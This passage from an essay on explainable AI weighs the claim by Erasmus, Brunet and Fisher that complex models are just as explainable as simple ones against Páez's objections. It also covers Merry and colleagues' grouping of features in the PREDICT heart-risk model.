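### Whether complex models are just as explainable

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, would count that printout as part of an explanation. They argue that adding complexity never makes something less explainable, and support this with four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. On one account, people explain an event by deducing it from particular facts and at least one law. For example, a steel ball moves across a table because magnetic fields attract iron and somebody has brought a magnet near. Adding the friction, the distance and more detailed laws makes the explanation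 harder to understand, but the ball's movement still follows from the premises.

They apply the same reasoning to a neural network that classifies breast tissue in X-ray images. One can explain a classification by listing the values in the image and all the network's weights, and calculating the output. In their view, a more complex network can still be explained, but the explanation is harder to understand. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

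If Erasmus and colleagues are right, a neural network that has learned the loan rule is exactly as explainable as the rule written on one line. For Bohlender and Köhl, the network is explainable only if some means can make the audience understand it. The disagreement is mostly about words. Erasmus and colleagues deny that an explanation has to produce understanding, and everyday speech partly supports them, since a teacher can explain something that her students don't yet grasp. But in their sense every neural network is explainable, so a bank could never fail a requirement for explainability. They also say that many people who call for explainability should be asking for understandability.

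*Axe the X in XAI* replies that their thesis is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always give a true description of what produced the output. Páez argues, for example, that a list of weights describes one artefact and lacks the generality of a scientific law, which is a reasonable objection to the deductive account.

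Páez also objects, less convincingly, that nobody can verify which parameter settings a network is using, because many different settings could give equally good predictions. But the bank stores its network's parameters in a file and can look them up. So a true description of the calculation is available, although hardly anyone could learn anything from it.

Merry and colleagues give a clearer account of when complexity matters. They imagine a linear model with 10,000 features. Each feature is easy to explain alone, because the model adds a fixed amount for each unit of it. Explaining the whole model also requires explaining how the features combine, and most people would learn almost nothing from the true statement that "all 10,000 contributions add up". Sorting the features into meaningful groups can help, if such groups exist. Merry and colleagues did this for PREDICT, a model that doctors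 in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of heart disease. They sorted its 12 predictors into four groups, including demographics and the effects of treatment.

With 10,000 arbitrary features there may be no such groups, and then the model as a whole may be impossible to explain to a doctor. She could still learn how much smoking adds to a patient's score, because that takes only one of the 10,000 numbers.
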